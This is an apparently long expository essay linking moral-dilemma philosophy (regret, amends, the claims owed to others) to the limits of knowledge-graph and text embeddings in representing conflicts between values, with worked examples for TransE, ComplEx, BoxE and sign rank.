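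Other responses keep agglomeration. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg took dilemmas to show that "ought" does not always imply "can". Bohse (2005), in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas*, accepts that dilemmas produce a real contradiction but keeps the deontic principles, which requires a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

Williams's solution leaves a second contradiction in place. Driving Ben guarantees that Maya does not drive Ana. If a duty to do something extends to whatever doing it guarantees in practice, Maya ought not to drive Ana, although she also ought to drive her. In standard deontic logic, no action is both obligatory and forbidden. Keeping the dilemma means giving up either that principle or the one about guarantees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers both more basic than the pair in the seven-line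 argument. Lemmon himself admitted that, without a ban on actions that are both obligatory and forbidden, only truisms and paradoxes remain. Many defenders of dilemmas prefer to drop the principle about guarantees, and the duty to wear a hat gives them some independent reason to distrust it.

Under Marcus's test, rules are consistent as long as people could obey all of them in some possible world. The test is a reply to a different objection, that rules which lead to dilemmas must be inconsistent. Maya's promises pass because there could be a world in which appointments never clash. This shows that promise-keeping is not self-contradictory, but it does not identify a faulty line in the argument or help Maya decide what to do on Friday morning.

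### The case against genuine dilemmas

McConnell keeps the deontic principles and denies that the first three lines can all be true. Most of the philosophical tradition agrees. Kant called a conflict of duties "inconceivable". W. D. Ross allowed conflicts between prima facie duties, which are considerations that would determine what the agent ought to do if nothing opposed them, but he held that only one can be the agent's actual duty.

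Defenders of dilemmas often describe a hard case and ask what the agent should do. McConnell replies that his position does not require an answer. Historians may have evidence for two conflicting hypotheses without knowing which is correct, and nobody concludes that both are wrong. This reply is reasonable for Sartre's student, who does not know whether he would ever reach the fighting, but much less convincing for Maya, who knows everything relevant and has no hidden reason to favour Ana.

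For symmetrical cases, philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist usually say that the duty is disjunctive. On this view, Maya ought to drive one friend or the other, just as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people ought to save one of them. Some philosophers find this less plausible when every available action is forbidden. Sophie's case seems to be like this, because she can save one child only by handing over the other.

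The dispute depends partly on how much the word "wrong" implies. Sayre-McCord counts a situation as a genuine dilemma only if every option open to the agent would warrant blame or guilt. By that standard, Maya is probably not in a dilemma, since it would be unfair to blame her for a change in a hospital's timetable.

But a disjunctive duty doesn't fully describe Maya's situation. She fulfils it by driving Ana, just as the donor fulfils his by giving to one charity, but she still owes Ben an explanation and perhaps his taxi fare, while the donor owes the other charity nothing. Sayre-McCord can accept this, because he thinks that disappointing someone's legitimate expectations can call for an apology even when the agent did nothing wrong. An opponent of dilemmas therefore has to account for Maya's promise to Ben as well as her disjunctive duty.

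### Regret, guilt and amends

Williams complained that moral philosophers had neglected the emotions, and how people feel after a choice became a main argument that moral dilemmas exist. Sartre's student will feel guilty about leaving his mother if he joins the Free French, and about avoiding the fight if he stays. If guilt would be appropriate in both cases, and is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, then he does wrong whatever he chooses.

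McConnell answers that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which is appropriate whenever some good has been lost, even unavoidably. An army medic who has to amputate a leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain without thinking that she acted wrongly. Insisting that the student should feel remorse instead assumes that he did something wrong, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

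Williams's own later account of regret supports this reply. According to *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, he proposed that regret involves a thought like "how much better if it had been otherwise", which people can have about a flood. *An encompassing account of regret* (2025) extends regret to the future and includes discomfort at anything that seems worse, given something we value, than it might have been. On both accounts regret responds to a loss of value, so it is not evidence of a broken duty.

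Regret is not all that remains, however. Sussman (2014) discusses a driver who has caused harm through no fault of his own. Other people should not resent him, and if he apologises they will tell him that there is nothing to forgive. Yet Sussman thinks something would be badly amiss if the driver reached that conclusion himself and never felt moved to ask for forgiveness. The case weakens the argument from guilt, since a feeling very like guilt can be fitting when nobody has done wrong. It also shows that the remainder is more than a loss and depends on who caused the harm, because a bystander can regret the same harm without needing anyone's forgiveness.

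Marcus gave the remainder a practical purpose. She held that people have a second-order duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer conflicts arise. Greenspan (1983) describes Marcus's example of a doctor who can save only one of two patients who need him equally. Guilt over the patient who died could motivate the doctor to ask for a second doctor on the ward. An opponent can reply that the death is reason enough to ask, and that seems right. But whether the motive is guilt or regret, the hospital has to know that two patients needed the same doctor at once, because a record containing only "patient saved" would give it no reason to hire anyone.

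### What a record of the choice would need to contain

Decision theory and machine learning define regret as the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. Maya's regret in this sense is zero if she drives Ana, and Sophie's is zero whichever child she saves. Because regret is zero whenever someone has chosen as well as possible, it cannot represent the moral remainder that philosophers describe in such cases. A single score for the chosen option cannot represent it either, since "drive Ana" could receive the same score if Maya had never promised Ben anything.

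A vector with one coordinate per value preserves more in the case of Sartre's student. Let staying again be (9, 2) and joining (2, 9), with devotion first. If he joins and the system keeps both vectors, their difference shows a loss of 7 points of devotion. But someone who gives up the clarinet for law might lose 7 points of music and owe nobody anything. The number measures the size of the loss, but doesn't show that the student owed devotion to anyone, or that he owed it to his mother. For Maya, the difference doesn't show even a loss, because her two options have the same coordinate for keeping promises.

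What both sides of the philosophical dispute need is a set of claims, each with the person who owes something and the person to whom they owe it. After Maya has driven Ana, the set might look like this:

| Who owes | To whom | What | Why | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Ana | A lift | A promise | Met |
| Maya | Ben | A lift | A promise | Unmet |
| Maya | Ben | An explanation and a taxi fare | The unmet promise | Open |

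A read-out could choose an action by sorting the claims into groups, as Horty does. The system would then have to mark Ben's claim "unmet" rather than delete it. "Unmet" is deliberately neutral. Defenders of dilemmas can take it to mean that Maya did wrong, while opponents can take it to mean only that she should make amends.

The table could not simply list apologies and other follow-up actions, because these do not always come from an unmet claim. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda, then encourages Belinda and offers her tips. The coach does this out of decency, not because Belinda had a right to a place. Some unmet claims also have no adequate follow-up. Lisa Tessman calls a requirement non-negotiable if no benefit could counterbalance its violation. For Sophie, the table would have to keep the row for the child who died, even though no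 follow-up action could make up for that unmet claim.

### Storing claims in vectors

A vector can hold such a table. With 10 people, 20 kinds of action and 3 possible statuses, there are 10 × 10 × 20 × 3 = 6,000 combinations of debtor, claimant, action and status. A vector of 6,000 numbers could have a 1 for each combination that applies and a 0 for every other. Adding the reasons for each claim would make the vector longer, but a decoder could still recover every row.

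Shorter vectors can fail to record who has which claim. Suppose a system represents the outcome by adding its vectors for "Ana", "met", "Ben" and "unmet". The sum is the same whichever friend got the lift, because order doesn't matter in addition, so no read-out could recover which friend Maya should apologise to. The system can avoid this by multiplying every entry in each person's vector by every entry in the vector for that person's status, then adding the results. Let Ana be (1, 0), Ben (0, 1), "met" (1, 0) and "unmet" (0, 1). "Ana met" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and "Ben unmet" becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 0, 0, 1). If Maya drives Ben instead, the total is (0, 1, 1, 0).

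Both of these codes rely mostly on the decoder and very little on the geometry. In the list of 6,000 numbers, replacing Ben with another claimant moves the vector equally far whether the replacement is his twin or a stranger. The vectors store the claims, but the distances and angles between them have no moral meaning.

A trained network may not learn a code like this. Training a text model to match passages on the same subject does little to make it encode which friend was left waiting. One could test a model by giving it two versions of Maya's story that differ only in whom she drove, then checking whether a read-out built from other stories correctly identifies whom she owes an apology in each. A direction that separates stories about dilemmas from other stories would not be enough to pass, because both versions are about the same dilemma.

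## Why do some knowledge-graph embeddings make conflicting values identical?

A text model may never learn to encode which values conflict in a story. A knowledge graph records each conflict explicitly as a triple, such as (honesty, conflicts with, kindness). Even when trained on these triples, TransE moves honesty and kindness towards the same point, and the better it fits the conflicts, the closer together they get.

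### A graph with two relations

A small example graph contains four values: safety, honesty, kindness and loyalty. Honesty conflicts with kindness and with loyalty, and safety outweighs the other three. "Conflicts with" is symmetric, so the graph lists each conflict in both directions, giving four conflict triples and three "outweighs" triples. "Conflicts with" is also many-to-many, since one value can conflict with several others. No value in the graph conflicts with itself, which leaves out cases like Sophie's choice. "Outweighs" runs one way only. The triple "safety outweighs honesty" is just an example of a one-way relation, and a pluralist may doubt that it holds in every situation. Any unlisted triple counts as false, so kindness and loyalty do not conflict.

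TransE's training pushes each true triple towards the equation head + relation = tail. Let $h$, $k$ and $l$ be the vectors for honesty, kindness and loyalty, and let $c$ be the vector for "conflicts with". A perfect fit requires

$$h + c = k \quad \text{and} \quad k + c = h.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $h + 2c = h$, so $c = 0$ and $h = k$. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason TransE cannot represent symmetric relations properly.

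Loyalty has the same embedding, because $h + c = l$ as well. Kindness and loyalty would coincide even if conflict held in only one direction, since both equal $h + c$. Similarly, if safety outweighs honesty, kindness and loyalty, then all three equal $s + o$, where $s$ is safety and $o$ is the "outweighs" relation. Safety can still differ from them, because $o$ need not be zero. But if honesty also outweighs kindness, then $h + o = k$. Since $h$ and $k$ are already equal, $o$ must be zero, and safety equals them too. TransE therefore cannot fit even a ranking of three values without making all three identical.

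### Allowing for error

Training never fits every triple perfectly, so a fairer version of TransE counts a triple as true when head + relation lands within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the tail. The two conflict triples for honesty and kindness then require

$$\|h + c - k\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|k + c - h\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Subtracting one error from the other gives $2(h - k)$, which is at most $2\varepsilon$ long, so honesty and kindness lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Kindness and loyalty both lie within $\varepsilon$ of $h + c$, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

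Adding the two errors leaves $2c$, so $c$ is at most $\varepsilon$ long. The error for "honesty conflicts with honesty" is $h + c - h = c$, so the model must count that triple as true. The same calculation applies to every item in the graph, so a single conflict between honesty and kindness makes the model count "safety conflicts with safety" as true, even though the graph contains no conflict involving safety.

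Apart from this, the tolerance helps a good deal. For example, suppose honesty is at 0 on a line, kindness at 1 and loyalty at −1, with $c = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Honesty is within 1 of both the others, so it conflicts with both. Kindness and loyalty are 2 apart, so they do not conflict. The three values are distinct, and the only mistake is that each value conflicts with itself.

The example is relevant to a dispute about TransE and related models. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, report two restrictions that Kazemi and Poole proved for these models. First, if a relation holds between each member of a set and itself, it must also be symmetric and transitive over that set. Second, if one entity has the relation to every member of a set, any other entity that has it to one member must have it to all of them. Because honesty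 conflicts with both kindness and loyalty, the second restriction means that if justice conflicts with kindness, it must also conflict with loyalty.

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert present the restrictions as holding even when a threshold decides which triples are true, but *HyperKG* (2019) proves that they disappear once the threshold is above zero. The values on the line illustrate this. Each value there conflicts with itself, but conflict is not transitive, since kindness conflicts with honesty and honesty with loyalty, but kindness does not conflict with loyalty. Justice could sit at 1.5, where it conflicts with kindness but not with loyalty.

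Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019) make a broader version of this reply in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function*. They argue that earlier proofs looked only at the scoring formula and ignored the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The loss function determines how much error a true triple may have. If every true triple may have an error of some fixed length greater than the length of $c$, TransE can represent a symmetric relation with a non-zero $c$. For example, if $c$ is (0, 1), honesty is (0, 0) and kindness is (2, 0), the errors in the two directions are (−2, 1) and (2, 1), which are equally long.

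This reply does not solve the problem of self-conflict, however. In the same example, the error for "honesty conflicts with honesty" is (0, 1), which is shorter than either of the true triples' errors. For any embedding, the errors for the two true triples are $c + (h - k)$ and $c - (h - k)$. They add up to $2c$, so at least one is as long as $c$, the error for self-conflict, or longer. If smaller errors mean more plausible triples, no loss function can make TransE rate both directions of a conflict as more plausible than self-conflict.

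A designer could have the read-out reject any triple with the same head and tail. This would remove the self-conflicts but not their cause, so the model would still classify candour and honesty as conflicting if their embeddings were close enough, as those of near-synonyms should be. The fix would also rule out real self-conflicts, such as when loyalty to one friend clashes with loyalty to another. TransE cannot record a self-conflict for loyalty without recording one for every other value, because the error is $c$ in each case. Nayyeri and colleagues accept that changing the loss function does not remove this limit.

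Ordinary tests of TransE would hardly reveal the problem, because each question in its Freebase sample has about 15,000 candidate answers and only one of them is a self-triple.

### Products, rotations and boxes

Other methods replace TransE's addition with a different operation. DistMult multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For a head $x$, a relation $r$ and a tail $y$, the score is

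$$\sum_j x_j\, r_j\, y_j,$$

and a higher score means a more plausible triple. One coordinate is enough for the conflicts in the small graph. Let honesty be 1, kindness −1, loyalty −2, safety 0 and "conflicts with" −1, and count a triple as true if its score is above zero. Honesty scores 1 with kindness and 2 with loyalty. Kindness with loyalty scores −2, honesty with itself scores −1, and everything involving safety scores 0. Every verdict is correct, and all four values are distinct.

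"Outweighs" has a direction, but multiplication gives the same result in any order, so DistMult always gives "safety outweighs honesty" the same score as "honesty outweighs safety". Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, note that DistMult treats every relation as symmetric and can still match the best models of its time when carefully tuned. This is probably because many facts in the standard tests make sense in only one direction. For example, a model may be tested on where a person was born, but never on where a city was born. Either of two values could outweigh the other, so good results on those tests are little evidence that DistMult works for values.

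RotatE, which Sun and colleagues introduced, uses complex numbers. Each coordinate is a point in a plane, and each relation turns the point around the origin by some angle. The error is

$$\|x \circ r - y\|, \quad \text{with } |r_j| = 1,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A half turn handles symmetry neatly. If honesty is 1 and "conflicts with" is −1, kindness is −1, and another half turn leads back to honesty. Honesty does not conflict with itself, because a half turn takes it to the opposite side of the origin.

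But a half turn takes honesty to only one place, so loyalty must also be −1, which makes it identical to kindness. With a tolerance, the two can again be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart. If kindness and loyalty also conflicted with each other, an exact fit would put all three values at the same point. A quarter turn could represent "outweighs" as a one-way relation, but everything that safety outweighs would again land on the same point. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) conclude in *BoxE* that RotatE solves the problem of symmetry but is otherwise as limited as TransE.

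*Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (2016) introduced ComplEx, which keeps DistMult's multiplication but makes the order of the two entities matter. It takes the real part of $\sum_j x_j r_j \bar{y}_j$, where the bar reverses the sign of the tail's imaginary part. For one coordinate with head $a + bi$, relation $p + qi$ and tail $u + vi$, this comes to

$$p(au + bv) + q(av - bu).$$

Swapping head and tail leaves the first term unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. A relation with $q = 0$ is therefore symmetric, and one with $p = 0$ runs one way. Two coordinates can hold the whole graph:

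| Item | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 | 1 |
| Honesty | 1 | $i$ |
| Kindness | −1 | $i$ |
| Loyalty | −2 | $i$ |
| "Conflicts with" | −1 | 0 |
| "Outweighs" | 0 | $i$ |

The first coordinate repeats the DistMult solution. In the second coordinate, "safety outweighs honesty" scores 1, the reverse scores −1, and "honesty outweighs kindness" scores 0. All seven true triples score above zero, and the other 25 possible triples do not.

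BoxE, a model by Abboud and colleagues, gives each entity a position and a "bump", a vector that shifts the other entity in a triple. Each relation has one box for heads and another for tails. A triple is true when the head's position plus the tail's bump falls inside the head box, and the tail's position plus the head's bump falls inside the tail box. Using the same box for both roles makes a relation symmetric. Suppose the box for "conflicts with" runs from −1 to 1, honesty has position 3 and bump 3, and kindness has −3 for both. When paired, both values land at 0, inside the box, while honesty paired with itself lands at 6, outside. Loyalty could have position −4 and bump −3 and also conflict with honesty, so two values that conflict with a third need not have the same embedding.

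The head and tail boxes for "outweighs" must not overlap, which is how *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (2024) represents one-way relations. The ranking that collapsed under TransE then fits on a single line. Suppose safety, honesty and kindness have positions 3, 2 and 1 and bumps −3, −2 and −1, and the head box runs from 1 to 2 and the tail box from −2 to −1. Adding honesty's bump to safety's position gives 1, and adding kindness's bump gives 2, so safety is in the head box in both pairs. Adding safety's bump to the position of either lower-ranked value puts that value in the tail box.

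### What full expressiveness guarantees

A model is fully expressive if, for any list of true triples and any separate list of false ones, some choice of vectors classifies them all correctly. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a quick way to show that a model is not fully expressive, which is to declare one triple true and its reverse false. DistMult cannot classify both correctly. ComplEx and BoxE are fully expressive, given enough dimensions.

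Abboud and colleagues prove that BoxE never needs more dimensions than the number of entities times the number of relations, which is eight for the small graph. *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* (2018) gives a similar bound for SimplE, a relative of DistMult in which each entity has one vector as a head and another as a tail. That bound is either the same product or the number of true triples plus one, whichever is smaller, and it is also eight here.

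These guarantees are weaker than they sound because, as Abboud and colleagues warn, fully expressive models can merely memorise their training data. The *Knowledge Graphs* survey observes that another model, TuckER, is trivially fully expressive because with enough dimensions it can store every triple separately. It would then be a lookup table, and nobody could learn anything from its geometry about a conflict missing from the graph.

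A model's inferences about missing triples depend on the rules it can represent. Suppose we add a relation to the graph, "tragically conflicts with", for conflicts in which nothing could make up for the loss. This relation should imply "conflicts with", but not the reverse, because most conflicts are not tragic. In TransE, one relation can imply another only if their vectors are equal, which would make every conflict tragic. SimplE can store any particular set of triples that obeys the rule, but *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* proves that it cannot enforce such a rule for new triples. BoxE can enforce it by placing the boxes for tragic conflict inside the boxes for conflict.

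DistMult and ComplEx can represent one rule of this kind, but combining two can force the model to adopt a further rule that is false. Suppose that "conflicts in medicine" and "conflicts in war" each imply "conflicts". Abboud and colleagues, citing Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, explain that such a model must then treat every medical conflict as a wartime conflict, or the reverse. BoxE cannot represent rules that chain two relations together, so it could score "safety outweighs honesty" and "honesty outweighs kindness" as true but "safety outweighs kindness" as false.

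The number of dimensions also matters. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert explain that a model with few dimensions has to find regularities in the graph, which may lead it to infer false triples. A model with too many dimensions may store the given triples and infer nothing new.

### How many dimensions a pattern of conflict needs

Suppose that three values all conflict with one another and none conflicts with itself. Write +1 for a conflict and −1 for no conflict:

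$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & +1 & +1 \\ +1 & -1 & +1 \\ +1 & +1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose each score is the dot product of a vector for the row and a vector for the column. The number of dimensions needed to reproduce a table of scores exactly is then the table's rank, the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a combination of the others. This table has rank 3, but a model only needs to get the signs right. Changing each −1 to −2 preserves every sign and makes the three rows add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the other two and the rank is 2. Rank 1 is impossible, because every row would then be a multiple of a single row. The smallest rank of any table with the right signs is called the sign rank, and here it is 2.

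The sign rank can stay low as the table grows. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, prove that this pattern has sign rank 3 for any table of four or more items (they treat the same table with its signs reversed). A thousand mutually conflicting values can fit in three dimensions if, for example, they are spaced evenly around a circle. The score for two values is then $1 - \delta$ minus the cosine of the angle between them, which a dot product in three dimensions can compute. A value paired with itself scores $-\delta$, and any other pair scores above zero if $\delta$ is below about 0.00002. Because $\delta$ has to be so small, a tiny error in the vectors would change the sign of some scores. Other patterns need more dimensions, and Alon and colleagues also prove that some tables with $N$ rows and $N$ columns have a sign rank close to the square root of $N$.

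Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, study how many dimensions are needed to avoid such fragile solutions. They measure the margin, the gap between the scores and the dividing line when all the vectors have length 1. If each item is related to at most $k$ others, $2k + 1$ dimensions are enough to get every sign right, however many items there are. So if no value conflicts with more than ten others, 21 dimensions are enough. With so few dimensions, the margin may be tiny. With no limit on dimensions, the best possible margin is at least roughly $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, and they prove that a model can get close to it with a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

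Large knowledge graphs can still need more dimensions than a model has. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, consider all models that score a possible tail by a dot product with a vector computed from the head and the relation. This includes DistMult and ComplEx but not TransE, RotatE or BoxE. With one dimension and three possible tails, such a model can rank the tails from left to right or from right to left, but never put the middle one first. More generally, a model needs at least as many dimensions as the sign rank to get the sign of every score right.

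Computing the sign rank is impractical for large graphs, so Badreddine and colleagues calculate a number of dimensions that is guaranteed to be enough. In FB15k-237, a standard test graph with 14,541 entities, one combination of head and relation has 4,364 correct tails, so the $2k + 1$ rule gives 8,729 dimensions. Arranging the entities in a better order reduces this to 1,185. For a biomedical graph with 93,773 entities, the figure falls from 58,657 to 6,051. The models they tested used 200 or 1,000 dimensions. The calculated figures are upper limits on the number of dimensions needed, so they do not prove that the models had too few.

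Experiments give some evidence that the limit on rank hurt the models' performance. Badreddine and colleagues removed the limit by replacing the models' final step with a weighted average of four sets of probabilities, which adds few parameters. They scored each model by averaging 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranked list, so a perfect model scores 1. With 1,000 dimensions, DistMult improved from 0.801 to 0.837 on the biomedical graph but fell from 0.331 to 0.311 on the much smaller FB15k-237. The improvements were concentrated in the larger and denser graphs, as the theory predicts.

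A graph of values is unlikely to be that large. A table with 500 columns cannot have a rank above 500, so vectors of 768 numbers have enough dimensions to represent any pattern of conflict among 500 values. Options and situations could outnumber the dimensions, because people can always describe new ones.

### Enough room, but poor learning

Text retrieval shows that a model can fail even when its vectors are large enough to represent the right answers. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* reports an experiment that used no text. The researchers adjusted the query and document vectors directly to fit the correct answers, with one query for every possible pair of documents, and added documents until the fit failed. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that vectors of 512 numbers could handle about 500,000 documents and vectors of 4,096 numbers about 250 million.

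The LIMIT test has 50,000 short profiles of people and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?". Each question has two correct profiles, and together the questions cover nearly every possible pair from a set of 46 profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles among their first 100 results. They also failed on a smaller version with only those 46 profiles. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question in that version correctly when given all the profiles and questions at once.

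A shortage of dimensions cannot explain why the models fail on the small version of LIMIT, although the researchers present it as an illustration of the limits of dimension. When they adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version, and the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. They acknowledge that this points to weaknesses other than dimension.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by keeping a model's document vectors fixed and searching directly, for each question, for a query vector that would find the correct documents. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, such vectors could find at least 95% of the correct documents. The models' own query vectors rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. Further training did not close the gap. On LIMIT, one model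 learned its training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new questions. A model that keeps a separate vector for each token found 99.8%.

Wikum and colleagues also prove that some tasks of this kind are hard to learn, even though a small network could answer every query perfectly. In their construction, each digit of a document's code depends on whether a query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can completely change which documents are correct. Any method that learns from averages over its training data, as common forms of neural-network training roughly do, would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

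Geometry can still be the obstacle in some tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs retrieval problems that would require exponentially many dimensions with one vector per item, but not with several. But for a small graph of values, learning the vectors seems to be the bigger problem.

### Conflicts that depend on the situation

Devotion and resistance conflict for Sartre's student only because his mother cannot travel with him. The conflict is therefore a relation among three items, the two values and the situation. A knowledge-graph triple links only two items, so it cannot include the situation.

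If a graph leaves out the situation and records only whether two values ever conflict, it would link nearly every value to every other, because almost any two values conflict in at least one situation. Linking each value separately to the situation would lose track of which values conflict with each other. For example, if honesty conflicts with kindness and devotion conflicts with resistance in the same situation, four separate links to that situation would not show those pairings.

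The standard solution is reification, which turns each fact into a separate item. The conflict becomes an item, "conflict 1", with links to devotion, to resistance and to the situation. The graph loses no information, but TransE still makes the two values identical. If $f$ is the vector for the conflict and $p$ is the relation "involves", then devotion and resistance both equal $f + p$. Using separate relations for the two sides, $p_1$ and $p_2$, gives devotion and resistance different vectors, but the difference between the two sides is then $p_1 - p_2$ in every conflict. If honesty is on the first side in its conflicts with kindness and with loyalty, kindness and loyalty get the same vector.

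ComplEx or BoxE would avoid that collapse. But reification also hides the pattern a model needs to learn, because every conflict becomes a separate item with its own vector, and a new conflict has no vector. Fatemi, Taslakian and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Hypergraph Embedding Meets Relational Algebra*, cite findings that embedding methods for ordinary knowledge graphs perform poorly on graphs converted from relations with more than two places. In the original Freebase database, 61% of relations are of this kind.

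Hypergraph embeddings directly score facts with three or more places for entities. Fatemi and colleagues' model, ReAlE, gives each relation a separate list of numbers for each place. It multiplies each entity's numbers by those for its place and adds up the products within short stretches of the lists, called windows. It then applies a non-linear function to each window's total and averages the results. ReAlE is fully expressive, but the proof uses one window for every true fact, so the guarantee again amounts to a list of the facts.

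To make conflict depend on the situation, BoxE needs only a third box and a bump from the situation. Suppose that devotion has position 3 and bump 3, resistance has position −3 and bump −3, and the box for conflicting values again runs from −1 to 1. If the situation "his mother cannot travel" has a bump of 0, both values land at 0 and conflict. If "his mother can travel" has a bump of 5, both land at 5, outside the box, and do not conflict. The stored vectors for devotion and resistance are the same in both situations, but their final positions change. The number of dimensions that guarantees BoxE can represent any such graph rises to the square of the number of entities for each relation. With 50 values and 50 situations, that is 10,000 dimensions per relation, although a particular graph may need far fewer.

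All these methods require the situation to be in the graph already. If another pupil brought Sartre a dilemma involving a different mother and a different war, it would have no vector. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert describe methods that learn from textual descriptions and can therefore make predictions about entities missing from the original graph. Such a method could compute a vector from a description of the new situation, but the learning problem that Wikum and colleagues found in text retrieval would then arise. "His mother can travel" and "his mother cannot travel" are almost the same sentence, yet the model would have to place them on opposite sides of the box.

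## Can distance or angle between vectors measure conflict between values?

The distance or angle between two values' vectors could be treated as the degree of conflict between them. This is simpler than using ComplEx or BoxE, which also learn numbers for the relation "conflicts with". People already draw values this way, with tradition on one side of a chart and novelty on the other. But distances and angles obey fixed rules whatever the training data, and conflict between values doesn't follow several of them.

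### The rules of distance

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, lists three axioms that any distance $\delta$ must satisfy:

$$\delta(a,b) \ge \delta(a,a) = 0, \qquad \delta(a,b) = \delta(b,a), \qquad \delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) \ge \delta(a,c).$$

If distance measures conflict, the first axiom, that every point is at distance zero from itself, implies that no value conflicts with itself. This rules out cases like Sophie's choice, where the same value gives a mother reason to save each of her two children but she can save only one. Mathematicians usually also require the distance between two different points to be greater than zero. Any two values would then have to conflict at least a little, even unrelated ones such as punctuality and a love of birdsong.

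The second axiom, symmetry, seems right for whether two values conflict but less plausible for how much they conflict. A father who puts ambition first may miss most of his daughter's childhood, while one who puts her first may lose only a promotion. In that case ambition interferes with devotion more than the reverse, and a single distance cannot represent both amounts.

The third axiom, the triangle inequality, is a bigger problem. Suppose devotion and resistance conflict to degree 9 for Sartre's student, while honesty conflicts with each only to degree 1. The distance between devotion and resistance can then be at most 1 + 1 = 2. Any value compatible with both sides of a conflict limits how far apart they can be.

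A designer could avoid this by adding 7 to every distance, since 16, 8 and 8 satisfy the axiom. With enough dimensions, distances can always rank conflicts correctly from mildest to most severe. Ten points in nine dimensions can all be equally far apart, and moving them slightly can put the distances between them in any order. But a distance of 8 would then represent almost no conflict, so only the order of the distances would be informative.

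Tversky himself studied similarity, which most psychologists of the time modelled as closeness in a space. To test symmetry, he gave 69 students 21 pairs of countries and asked which order they preferred when comparing them. For one pair, 66 students preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair, with the countries in opposite orders. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. Against the triangle inequality, he gave only an example. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. Tversky still considered symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts.

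His alternative, the contrast model, compares lists of features:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the features of the two items, and $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. Suppose people know four features of North Korea and ten of China, the two countries share three, and every feature is equally prominent. Let $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, so that the unshared features of the country mentioned first count for more. North Korea's similarity to China is 3 − 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.8, while China's similarity to North Korea is 3 − 5.6 − 0.2 = −2.8. Both results come from the same two lists of features, which a system could store as vectors of ones and zeros. The vectors are therefore adequate, but distance would be the wrong way to compare them.

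Even a perfect measure of dissimilarity would not measure conflict, because dissimilarity depends on what two values are about, while conflict depends on whether someone can act on both. Punctuality and a love of birdsong have little in common but rarely conflict. Loyalty to a brother and loyalty to a sister are almost the same value, but they may conflict sharply in a family quarrel.

### Why text models place opposites close together

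Text embeddings often fail to separate even plain opposites, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and opposites usually occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ by one word. Training sentence embeddings to match those of other sentences on the same subject adds to the effect.

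Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine models gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. Cao then tested a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For pairs rated below 0.2, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99% of cases. That may be reasonable, since the partner was usually about something else. But for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, meaning roughly equivalent, the negation was still closer about half the time.

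Opposite opinions are hard to separate by cosine for the same reason. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), texts on the same subject typically have cosines within 0.05 to 0.10 of each other, even when they express opposite sentiments.

The vectors often still contain the missing information, and reading them differently can recover much of it. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) describes an earlier method that lightly transforms ordinary word vectors so that cosine cleanly separates synonyms from antonyms. Cao improved the models' handling of negation without retraining them, by giving more weight to some coordinates. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports that projecting unchanged sentence embeddings onto about 20 dimensions was enough to recover people's preferences.

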